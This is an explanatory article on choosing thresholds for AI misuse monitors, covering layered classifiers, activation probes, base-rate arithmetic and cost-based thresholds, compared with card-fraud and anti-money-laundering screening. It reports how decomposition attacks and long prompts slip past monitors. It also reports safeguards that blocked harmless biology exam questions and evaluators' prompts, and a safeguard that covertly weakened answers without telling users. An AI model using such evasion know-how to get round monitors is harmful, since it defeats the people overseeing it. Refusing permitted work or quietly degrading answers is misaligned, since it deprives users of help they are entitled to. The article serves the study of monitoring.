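# Setting thresholds for AI misuse monitors when false positives burden legitimate users

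## What a misuse monitor does and what its threshold decides

A misuse monitor is an automated system, separate from the AI model, that scores the traffic between users and the model for likely abuse, such as attempts to get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. When a score passes a set value, called the threshold, the provider's software responds, for example by withholding the answer, sending the case to a human reviewer or restricting the account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run such monitors.

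No monitor separates abuse from honest work perfectly, so the provider has to decide where to set the threshold. A lower, stricter threshold stops more abuse but also interrupts more people who have done nothing wrong, and a higher one does the reverse. Telling abuse from honest work is hard partly because the same words can serve either purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a developer who wants to repair a program or from someone who wants to break into it.

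### One request through a deployed system

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public account of how it tested and protected a model it released in September 2026, is detailed enough for readers to follow such a request from start to finish.

The first layer of defence against misuse is the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests that its policies forbid. But this training can fail, because users find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model does what it would normally refuse. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call this layer brittle. An external monitor is therefore added as a second layer.

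Suppose the model starts to answer. A fast classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, checks whether the conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. A question about vulnerabilities concerns cybersecurity, so a slower, specially trained model then assigns the answer to a threat type and blocks it if that type is high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also checks activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. If their pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while another check runs, then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

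OpenAI also keeps a record of each account's risk. When that risk reaches a set level, the company may escalate the account to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a person. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply a stricter blocking setting, invite the user to apply for trusted access (looser restrictions, still with monitoring, for people who have proved who they are and what they work on), or suspend or ban the account. The company calls this a coarse tool and accepts that its systems may flag some valuable defensive work. Astra also has a separate misalignment monitor, which checks whether the model is acting against its user's instructions rather than whether the user is misusing the model.

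OpenAI's public card leaves out details that might help attackers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring step more exactly in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their monitor is a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations of Google's Gemini model and returns a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above the threshold, the provider can run a protective measure instead of giving the ordinary answer. The researchers also tested a version with two thresholds. Requests below the lower one pass, requests above the upper one count as attacks, and those in between go to a full language model for classification. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

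What the user notices depends on the action. For its Fable 5 models, Anthropic mostly uses a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. It adds that the checks cover files, search results and stored memory, so people can set them off with text they never typed. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, written for an earlier model, warns developers that git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that label versions of a program, can trip filters meant for weapons queries, because the filters react to anything that resembles encoded text. With a fallback, such a developer gets a somewhat weaker answer. A block leaves them with no answer, human review can mean a delay and some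 loss of privacy, and a ban cuts them off from the whole service. A provider can set a different threshold for each of these four actions.

Providers also have to choose whether to score a single request, a session (one conversation, or one run of an agent that works through a task with software tools), or an account over weeks. The choice changes what an error rate means. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and wrong triggers, and a session can hold many requests. If a monitor wrongly flagged one legitimate request in 1,000, independently each time, a session of 50 legitimate requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrong flag.

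A single request can also look harmless when the session is harmful. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into pieces that would each pass a filter. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of 582 such attacks, each split into between three and thirteen sub-requests. In one of them, an agent drafts an email to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and completes the theft at message 68. A flag at message 1 would have interrupted work that was still harmless, and one at message 71 would have come after the data was stolen. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The best did well on the usual measures, which give credit for a flag anywhere in the session, but all of them were poor at placing the first flag between the first harmful step and the last. A monitor can therefore catch a high share of harmful sessions but flag many of them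 too late to help.

### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

In an imaginary set of 1,000 requests, 100 are abuse and 900 are legitimate. Real traffic contains far less abuse, but round numbers make the counting easier. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags 125 requests. Each of the 1,000 falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is abuse and whether the monitor flagged it.

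| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse (100) | Caught abuse: 80 | Miss, or false negative: 20 |
| Legitimate (900) | False positive: 45 | Correct pass: 855 |

The base rate is the share of all requests that are abusive, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of abusive requests that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are abusive, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

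People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. The false-positive rate divides the 45 wrongly flagged requests by all 900 legitimate requests, which gives 5%. Dividing the same 45 by the monitor's 125 flags shows that 36% of its flags are wrong. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision also depends on the base rate. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark made to study it, so they report recall at a false-positive rate below 10% and avoid summary scores that change with the proportion of misuse.

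A provider can read a calibrated score as a probability. If 50 of the 1,000 requests have a calibrated score of 0.2, ten of those 50 are abuse. Many scores are not calibrated. The monitors in the same benchmark rate suspicion from 1 to 10, and a request that scores 6 is more suspicious than one that scores 4, but neither score gives the chance that the request is abuse. A provider can use such a ranking to set a threshold by trial and error, but can't work out from the score alone whether a given request is worth blocking.

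All these rates depend on what counts as a flag and what counts as abuse, and both definitions vary between publications. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, counts a message as flagged when the service recommends an action such as review or blocking, but not when it only records the message. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, which includes dual-use work (work that can serve good or harmful ends) such as virology and toxicology. A virologist with an honest question about a virus may therefore lose access to the stronger model without being counted as a false positive under that definition. Here, a false positive means any legitimate case that the monitor flags, including the virologist's.

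### Moving the threshold and improving the monitor

If the 1,000 requests are arranged by score from 0 to 1, the legitimate ones cluster towards 0 and the abusive ones towards 1. The two groups overlap in the middle, where defenders and attackers have typed much the same thing. The threshold is a point on this scale, and the monitor flags every request that scores above it.

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might increase the number of abusive requests the monitor catches from 80 to 92 out of 100, but false positives would rise from 45 to 135. Raising it to 0.8 might reduce false positives to 9, but the monitor would then catch only 55 of the abusive requests. As long as some legitimate requests score higher than some abusive ones, no threshold can eliminate both false positives and missed abuse.

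A better monitor separates the scores of abusive and legitimate requests more clearly. With the threshold back at 0.5, it might catch 90 abusive requests and wrongly flag 18 legitimate ones, which the old monitor could not do at any of the three settings.

Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini gives an example of this. They compared a simple probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, with one that scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest result. On short prompts, the second probe made fewer errors of both kinds. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, against 1.05% for the simple probe, and missed 8.58% of attacks, against 13.69%. On very long prompts, there was a tradeoff. The simple probe missed 99% of attacks, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of words dilutes the effect of one harmful passage, while the second probe missed only 3%. But the second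 probe also wrongly flagged more harmless long prompts, 1.23% against 0.5%. Most providers would presumably accept those extra false alarms to catch so many more attacks.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a monitor has improved or its threshold has moved. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier also wrongly flagged more requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic was already deliberately blocking some requests that were probably benign, as a safety margin. The August update to the biology classifier, by contrast, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic retrained that classifier on more detailed rules and checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful and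 dual-use content, so some of the reduction probably came from better classification. However, the announcement gives no miss rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the reduction came from a better monitor and how much from a looser threshold.

### Anomaly monitors, card fraud and money laundering

A misuse monitor flags behaviour that resembles known abuse, while an anomaly monitor flags any departure from normal behaviour. The distinction comes from network security, where InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* warns that anomaly detection depends on a statistical definition of "normal" and can produce many false positives. For language models, *Living Off the LLM* (2025) suggests alerts for unusual access times or volumes and for excessive requests to generate scripts. Such alerts would flag an engineer working through the night before a deadline but miss a patient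 attacker who works office hours, though a misuse monitor might still recognise the attacker's requests. However, anomaly detection can catch kinds of abuse that nobody has seen before. Providers can use both approaches together, particularly when they review whole accounts.

Card issuers, the banks behind customers' payment cards, had to choose thresholds before providers of AI models did. An issuer's software scores each purchase for fraud, using details such as the amount, the place and the customer's past spending. The issuer has to approve or decline the purchase within milliseconds, so no person can review it first. The industry calls the refusal of an honest purchase a false decline. Cardholders dispute payments they did not make, sometimes weeks later, which gives the issuer a steady supply of approved purchases that it now knows were fraudulent. It learns much less about the purchases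 it refused, because they leave no payment to dispute.

Anti-money-laundering teams work more slowly. Launderers move the proceeds of crime through accounts to hide where the money came from, and most countries require banks to watch for them. Software raises alerts for suspicious patterns, such as repeated cash deposits just under the amount that triggers a report, or money that arrives and leaves on the same day. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or passes it on for investigation. If the suspicion stands, the bank files a report with a government agency (in the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network). The bank seldom learns the outcome, and the law generally forbids it from telling the customer about the report.

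AI misuse monitoring works about as fast as card fraud screening but gets poorer feedback, and its errors are harder to value. A card issuer can estimate that a missed fraud costs roughly the value of the purchase plus some handling, and that a false decline loses a fee and perhaps a customer. An AI provider has no comparable figure for the harm from a working exploit or advice on growing a virus. It also doesn't receive disputes as a card issuer does. The victim of an attack rarely knows whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one, so the provider never receives labelled cases for most of its misses.

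The worst case is also more severe for AI misuse than for card fraud. A spending limit caps the loss from a stolen card. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 because, it said, misuse in such a field could be catastrophic. A card issuer can tune its threshold using last year's losses, but a provider worried about a biological weapon has no such record.

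## Why most flags are wrong when abuse is rare

Legitimate requests to an AI model vastly outnumber abusive ones, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. In the imaginary set of 1,000 requests, one in ten was abuse and 64% of the monitor's flags were correct. If only one request in 10,000 were abuse, about one in 625 flags from the same monitor at the same threshold would be correct.

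### Calculating precision

Suppose a provider receives one million requests, 100 of them abusive, and runs a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. That false-positive rate is a seventh of the better Gemini probe's on short prompts, at about the same recall. The monitor catches 90 of the abusive requests, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%.

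The general formula follows the same steps. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then correct flags make up πR of all traffic and wrong flags make up (1 − π)F, so:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones makes it easier to see what each number contributes:

correct flags / wrong flags = π / (1 − π) × R / F

In the example, the first factor is 1/9,999 and the second is 900, which gives about nine correct flags for every 100 wrong ones. Perfect recall would raise precision from 8% to only 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to 47%. When abuse is rare, most of the possible improvement in precision comes from fewer false positives, because recall can't go above 100% but the false-positive rate can keep falling.

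This argument came into computer security with Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare something is when interpreting a positive result. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson applied the same reasoning to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a system caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 innocent records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson assumed the traffic figures rather than measuring them, but the result holds wherever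 the base rate is that low.

Axelsson also worked out how far an operator can trust the absence of an alarm. In the example of a million requests, the monitor passes 998,910, and only ten of them are abuse. That share is small largely because abuse is rare, as 99.99% of the requests were legitimate before any monitoring. The ten misses could still do serious harm.

The base rate for AI misuse is hard to know, partly because providers rarely find out about the misuse they miss. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict that an agent's actions will end in harm, uses a figure of roughly 8% for malicious queries in real deployments. At that base rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has a precision of 44%, so most of its flags are wrong. The base rate for the most serious kinds of misuse is probably much lower, because one of the two datasets behind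 the 8% is about toxic language, which is presumably far more common than attempts to build a weapon.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against deception such as scam calls, recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible base rates. For the monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the range looks like this:

| Share of requests that are abuse | Precision |
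|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

A provider that doesn't know whether abuse is one request in 1,000 or one in 100,000 can't tell whether about half its flags are right or fewer than one in 100.

A provider can also raise the base rate that a monitor faces by running it only where abuse is more likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking high-value decisions, such as large transfers, rather than every interaction. A second monitor that checks only the first one's flags also faces a higher base rate, since 8% of the 1,090 flagged requests are abuse. If it has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% on those requests, it confirms 81 abusive ones and about ten legitimate ones, a precision of 89%. It misses nine abusive requests that the first monitor caught. A larger problem is that the two monitors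 may make the same mistakes. If the first wrongly flags a virology question, the second may well do the same, because both react to the same content.

### A strong test score with few correct alerts

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) calculated how much the rarity of attacks affects a detector's results. In the attacks they studied, an outsider plants instructions in something that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. The same arithmetic applies when the user is the one misusing the system. The researchers reviewed eleven earlier evaluations of detectors for such attacks. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

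They then trained several detectors on a public collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. One was a simple statistical model that scored each finished session on which tools the agent had called and on features such as session length. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data, then tested it on 831 attacked and 825 unattacked sessions that were not in the training data.

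The detector had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.879. AUROC measures how well scores separate two groups across all thresholds. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because each comparison uses one session of each kind, AUROC doesn't change with the base rate.

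At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of legitimate sessions. About half the test sessions were attacks, so precision, the share of flags that are correct, was around 80%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 7.6%. In 1,000 sessions, the detector would raise about 203 alerts, about 15 of them for real attacks. At a 0.1% attack rate, precision would fall to 0.4%. The detector's AUROC would be 0.879 in all three cases.

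These precisions come from the formula, not from live traffic, and the detector is much cruder than a commercial misuse monitor. Its false-positive rate is nearly 200 times the one in the million-request example. A higher threshold would also improve precision, but it would reduce recall. Averaged across thresholds, the detector's precision at a 2% attack rate was 23%. The study therefore doesn't establish how often a provider's flags are wrong, but it does show that a respectable AUROC is not evidence that most alerts will be real.

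Precision also depended on the mix of legitimate sessions. The detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the legitimate sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The 7.6% figure is for a mix with 27% hard negatives.

The same thing happened with AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it would have had a precision of 32% at a 2% attack rate on one benchmark and 5% on another. The 32% estimate is rough, with an interval from 20% to 59%, but the false-positive rate was 4% on the first benchmark and 31% on the second. A provider whose customers include many security companies could get much worse precision than a rival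 with the same monitor and base rate.

Even a perfect result on legitimate cases may prove little if the test is small. Another of the detectors, which read the full text of each session, flagged none of the 825 unattacked sessions. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, if 1 in 10,000 sessions were abusive, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. To be confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need roughly 30,000 legitimate cases with no wrong flags. The researchers also traced this detector's perfect score to quirks in how the synthetic sessions were written, and it did no better than chance on a second benchmark.

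### Three percentages that people confuse

In the example of a million requests, three quite different percentages could all pass for "the error rate".

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic flagged | 1,090 of 1,000,000 requests | 0.11% |
| False-positive rate | 1,000 of 999,900 legitimate requests | 0.1% |
| Share of flags that are false | 1,000 of 1,090 flags | 92% |

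When abuse is rare, the share of all traffic that a monitor flags is a close upper limit on its false-positive rate (the share of legitimate traffic it flags), because almost all traffic is legitimate. A provider can therefore find this limit by counting its flags, without knowing which are right.

The third, the share of alerts that are wrong, is what banks mean when they say that 95% of their money-laundering alerts are "false positives". That figure matters mainly to the analysts who read the alerts. It doesn't mean that the software flags 95% of honest customers. If a bank's software raised 1,000 alerts on a million transactions and 950 were wrong, its false-positive rate would be about 0.1%. A monitor's critic and its owner can therefore both be right when one says that 92% of its flags are wrong and the other says that it leaves 99.9% of legitimate requests alone.

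### Requests, sessions and people

A small false-positive rate per request can give a user a large chance of being wrongly flagged. Anthropic has reported a refusal rate of about 0.05% for one classifier in production. If a monitor's false-positive rate per request were 0.05% and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in n legitimate requests would be 1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ. This is 2.5% for a session of 50 requests and 63% for a month of 2,000.

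Counting by account changes precision as well. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and five of those accounts send all the abuse, 20 abusive requests each. The monitor again wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests. If the provider acts against an account after one flag, it will act against about 950 innocent accounts and the five abusive ones, so more than 99% of the affected accounts will be innocent. If it waits for three flags, it will still almost certainly catch all five abusers and, if errors are independent, will act against only one or two innocent accounts.

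But a monitor's errors are seldom independent. Suppose the same 1,000 wrong flags all fall on 100 accounts, ten each. Only 100 innocent users would be flagged, rather than about 950, but the provider would act against all of them under the three-flag rule, and 95% of the accounts it acted against would be innocent. Before a provider uses repeated flags as evidence against someone, it needs to check whether honest users also get flagged repeatedly.

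### Anthropic's figure for Fable 5

Anthropic's launch figure, that safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, is the share of all sessions flagged. It therefore limits the false-positive rate per session. Even if every trigger was wrong, only about 5% of legitimate sessions could have had one.

The figure doesn't show what share of the triggers were wrong. If the true trigger rate was close to 5% and one session in 1,000 was abusive, at least 98% of the sessions that triggered a safeguard were legitimate. Many of those triggers would have been intended by Anthropic, which had chosen to send most biology and chemistry requests to its weaker Opus 4.8 model.

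A reader also can't convert the figure into a rate per request without knowing how many requests a session contains. If requests trigger the monitor independently, flagging 5% of sessions corresponds to flagging about 1% of requests when each session has five requests, and about 0.1% when each has 50.

The average could also hide large differences between users. If biologists and security engineers accounted for 4% of sessions and all of their sessions triggered a safeguard, compared with 1% of everyone else's, the average would be 4.96%. Analysts at Constellation Research make this objection in *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance*, arguing that the important question is whose work the safeguards affect.

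Another Fable 5 safeguard weakened the model's answers about building frontier AI systems without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, so the real share may well have been lower, but it would still have been far above 0.03%.

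*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers objected within hours, and that the company apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Much of the researchers' anger was about the secrecy, so the episode doesn't cleanly measure how much the restriction itself burdened them. But it does show how little we can predict about the reaction from a figure like 0.03% of traffic.

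### Why wrong flags fall on the same people

A monitor responds to what people write, which depends largely on their jobs. A virologist writes about viruses all day, while a novelist might mention one once a year. If a monitor tends to mistake one virology question for abuse, it will probably do the same with the next.

Legitimate security work overlaps with abuse to an especially large degree. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards divides requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The second, "high-risk dual use", includes writing exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this work daily and that only context distinguishes honest requests from harmful ones, but it blocks these requests until it can better identify trustworthy users. It also blocks a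 large fraction of the third category, "low-risk dual use", which includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Security engineers can therefore expect interruptions even if the classifier follows its rules accurately.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards also kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, which refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

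*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test from June, breaks down false positives by subject. The tester asked the model 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

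One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The older Opus 4.8 model answered all 120 questions. With only 15 questions per subject, the rate for each subject is imprecise, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier, but the gap between biology and philosophy is too wide to be chance. The tester suggests that the cyber classifier either responds to code and practical requests rather than concepts, or is much more accurate than the biology classifier.

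The classifier blocked 36% of the questions in this test, but that rate depends on which subjects the tester chose. It blocked 43 of the 60 questions (72%) in the four life-science and chemistry subjects. If only one question in 100 came from those subjects and the classifier blocked nothing else, the overall rate would be 0.7%, but a biology student would still have most of their questions blocked.

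For the same reason, a provider can greatly improve its average without helping the people it interrupts most. When Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in August, this mainly helped with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and the company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

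## Pricing the two errors: the threshold that minimises expected cost

A monitor's threshold may be sensible even if 92% of its flags are wrong. If a miss does a thousand times as much harm as a false positive, a provider can accept many false positives to prevent one miss. Cost-sensitive learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with errors that do unequal harm, expresses this comparison as a formula.

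### Deriving the threshold

The standard derivation comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which starts from the principle that a decision-maker should choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A calibrated score gives a request a probability p of being abuse. If the provider blocks the request, there is a chance of 1 − p that it was legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the provider lets it through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

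p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a false positive costs $5 and a miss costs $5,000. The threshold is 5/5,005, or just under 0.1%. For a request with a 0.2% chance of being abuse, letting it through costs $10 on average and blocking it costs $4.99, so the provider should block it. At a 0.05% chance, letting it through costs $2.50 and blocking it costs about $5, so the provider should let it through.

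Blocking a request that is 99.8% likely to be legitimate can be rational if missing a case of misuse would do far more harm than blocking a legitimate user. Elkan makes the same point about card payments, where a bank can rationally refuse a large purchase that is probably honest. A threshold of 50% would be right only if the two errors were equally harmful.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a provider that can't put a dollar value on either error can still use the formula if it can say how many false positives it would accept to prevent one miss. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated score already reflects it. If abuse became rarer, a monitor that stayed calibrated would give most requests lower scores, and fewer would exceed the same threshold.

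The formula applies to the least suspicious request that the monitor flags, not to the average flag. In the earlier example of a million requests, the monitor flagged 90 abusive requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones. If each wrong flag costs $5 and each correct one prevents $5,000 of harm, the wrong flags cost about $5,000 in total and the correct ones prevent $450,000 of harm, so the monitor is worth running despite its 8% precision. But if the least suspicious flagged request had a 2% chance of being abuse, the threshold would be too high. The provider could reduce its costs by flagging more requests, until the least suspicious one had about a 0.1% chance of being abuse.

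Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In the cost table published with one loan dataset, refusing a good borrower costs a bank 1 unit, lending to a bad one costs 5, and a correct decision costs nothing. But refusing any applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, so the 1 unit is a missed profit. Here, correcting the table changes the total costs but leaves the threshold at one in six. Other accounting mistakes do change the threshold. If a provider counted the same $5 both as a loss when it blocked an honest user and as a gain when it served one, it would double C_FP and set its threshold at 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

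### Costs that vary from case to case

In card fraud, the cost of a miss depends on the size of the purchase. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a purchase loses $20 of goodwill if the purchase was honest and gains $20 if it was fraudulent, because the refusal may prevent further fraud. If the bank approves the purchase, it earns 2% of the amount if the purchase was honest and loses the full amount if it was fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 purchase if the chance of fraud is above 40%, a $100 purchase above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase above about 4%.

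*Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk* (Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues, 2013) tested a simpler version on real payments. It assumed that every alert costs €2.50, whether right or wrong, because someone has to investigate it and contact the cardholder. A missed fraud costs the amount of the purchase. The bank should therefore raise an alert when the probability of fraud multiplied by the amount exceeds €2.50, so the threshold is 5% for a €50 purchase and 0.1% for a €2,500 one.

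Their test set held 125,000 purchases from a European card processor, including 600 frauds worth €148,562. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, reduced the total cost to €45,504 with a single threshold tuned to minimise it. A threshold that varied with the purchase amount cut the cost by another €8,870, although recall fell by almost 25% because the system let small frauds through and concentrated on large ones. Treating every missed fraud as 100 times as costly as an alert, whatever the amount, gave worse results than not using the cost rule.

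The rule's obvious gap is that it never flags a purchase below €2.50, however suspicious. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) points out that thieves may test a stolen card with one or two transactions before spending larger sums, and that a system that looks only at the amount may miss these tests. Some researchers therefore price a miss at the card's remaining credit, since a thief who succeeds once can spend the rest. The early steps of a decomposition attack pose a similar problem for an AI provider.

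The cost of a false positive can vary too. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) uses a fixed cost for investigating an alert but suggests that a bank could vary the cost according to how much trouble the alert causes the cardholder. Wallny (2022), in *False Positives in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, found that earlier cost calculations had left out the financial impact of false declines. If C_FP omits the cost of losing customers, whether for a bank or an AI provider, the threshold will be too low.

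An AI provider can set different costs for different kinds of misuse, even though it has no purchase amount to use. If a false positive costs $5 and a miss costs $500, as a provider might assume for clumsy phishing emails, the threshold is about 1%. If a miss costs $50,000, as it might assume for working exploits, the threshold falls to 0.01%. These prices become much harder to defend when a miss could be catastrophic.

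### A bank that improved its precision and lost more money

Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, used data from the Spanish bank BBVA on about 900 million card transactions over roughly three years. Software generated more than 200 features for each purchase, many from the card's history, such as its average purchase and the number of countries where the customer had used it. The researchers trained a random forest on these features and tested it on 1.85 million purchases.

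Each threshold was set to catch about 89% of frauds, so that the systems could be compared at the same recall. BBVA's existing system had a precision of 0.12. A random forest using only the current purchase's details reached 0.19, and adding the card's history raised this to 0.41. Wrong refusals fell from 289,124 to 53,592. Since recall barely changed, the improvement came from a better monitor and not just a looser threshold.

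But the bank would have lost more money with the new system. The researchers then multiplied each fraud probability by the purchase amount and set a new threshold on the result, again aiming for 89% recall.

| System | Precision | Cost of wrong refusals | Cost of missed fraud | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 0.12 | €319,000 | €125,000 | €445,000 |
| New system, by probability | 0.41 | €39,000 | €639,000 | €678,000 |
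| New system, by probability × amount | 0.22 | €184,000 | €72,000 | €255,000 |

The existing system and the first version of the new one missed similar numbers of frauds (4,741 and 5,247), but the average missed fraud was worth about €26 under the existing system and €122 under that first version. Weighting by amount lost about two-thirds of the gain in precision but still cut the total cost by €190,000 compared with the existing system.

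These totals depend on a low price for wrong refusals. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the wrongly declined purchases would go through on a second try and that the bank would lose the other half, along with a fee of 1.75% on each. A wrongly refused €100 purchase therefore costs the bank about 88 cents, while a missed €100 fraud costs it €100. Put into Elkan's formula, these prices give a threshold of about 0.9% for purchases of any size, because the amount appears in both costs and cancels out. (Weighting by amount helped in the study because the researchers had fixed the number of frauds to catch, so it made sense to catch the largest.)

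A bank that set its threshold from these prices would refuse any purchase with more than about a 1-in-115 (0.9%) chance of being fraudulent. About 2.3% of purchases in the test data were fraudulent, so it would have refused even a purchase of average risk. Few banks would accept that, presumably because a refusal costs them more than a fee. The researchers left the effect of refusals on customer retention for later work.

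The 2.3% is also unusually high because every card in the test had at least one fraud. Fraud is far rarer across all of BBVA's cards, so precision would be lower for all three systems.

### What Google's weights imply

Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for their Gemini misuse probes by weighting error rates rather than putting a dollar value on each error. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false-positive rate on look-alike prompts, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on validation data. They explain that attacks are rare, that the monitor should almost never flag ordinary prompts, and that it is acceptable to flag a look-alike occasionally.

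Google's researchers weight the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate. But 1% of legitimate traffic is far more requests than 1% of abuse, so we need the base rate to find the cost of a single error of each kind.

As before, let π be the base rate and F the false-positive rate, and let M be the miss rate, the share of abusive requests that the monitor lets through. The expected cost per request is

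(1 − π) × F × C_FP + π × M × C_FN

The researchers' weighted error, leaving out look-alikes and a constant divisor, is

w_FP × F + w_FN × M

Both expressions rank thresholds in the same order if w_FP is to w_FN as (1 − π) × C_FP is to π × C_FN. Rearranging gives

C_FN / C_FP = (w_FN / w_FP) × (1 − π) / π

If one request in 10,000 is abusive, weights of 5 and 50 imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as costly as a false positive (0.1 × 9,999), the same ratio as in the $5 and $5,000 example. This base rate is only an illustration, since the paper doesn't give one for Gemini, and the implied ratio changes almost in inverse proportion to it.

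| Share of requests that are abuse (illustrative) | Implied cost of a miss, in false positives |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 |

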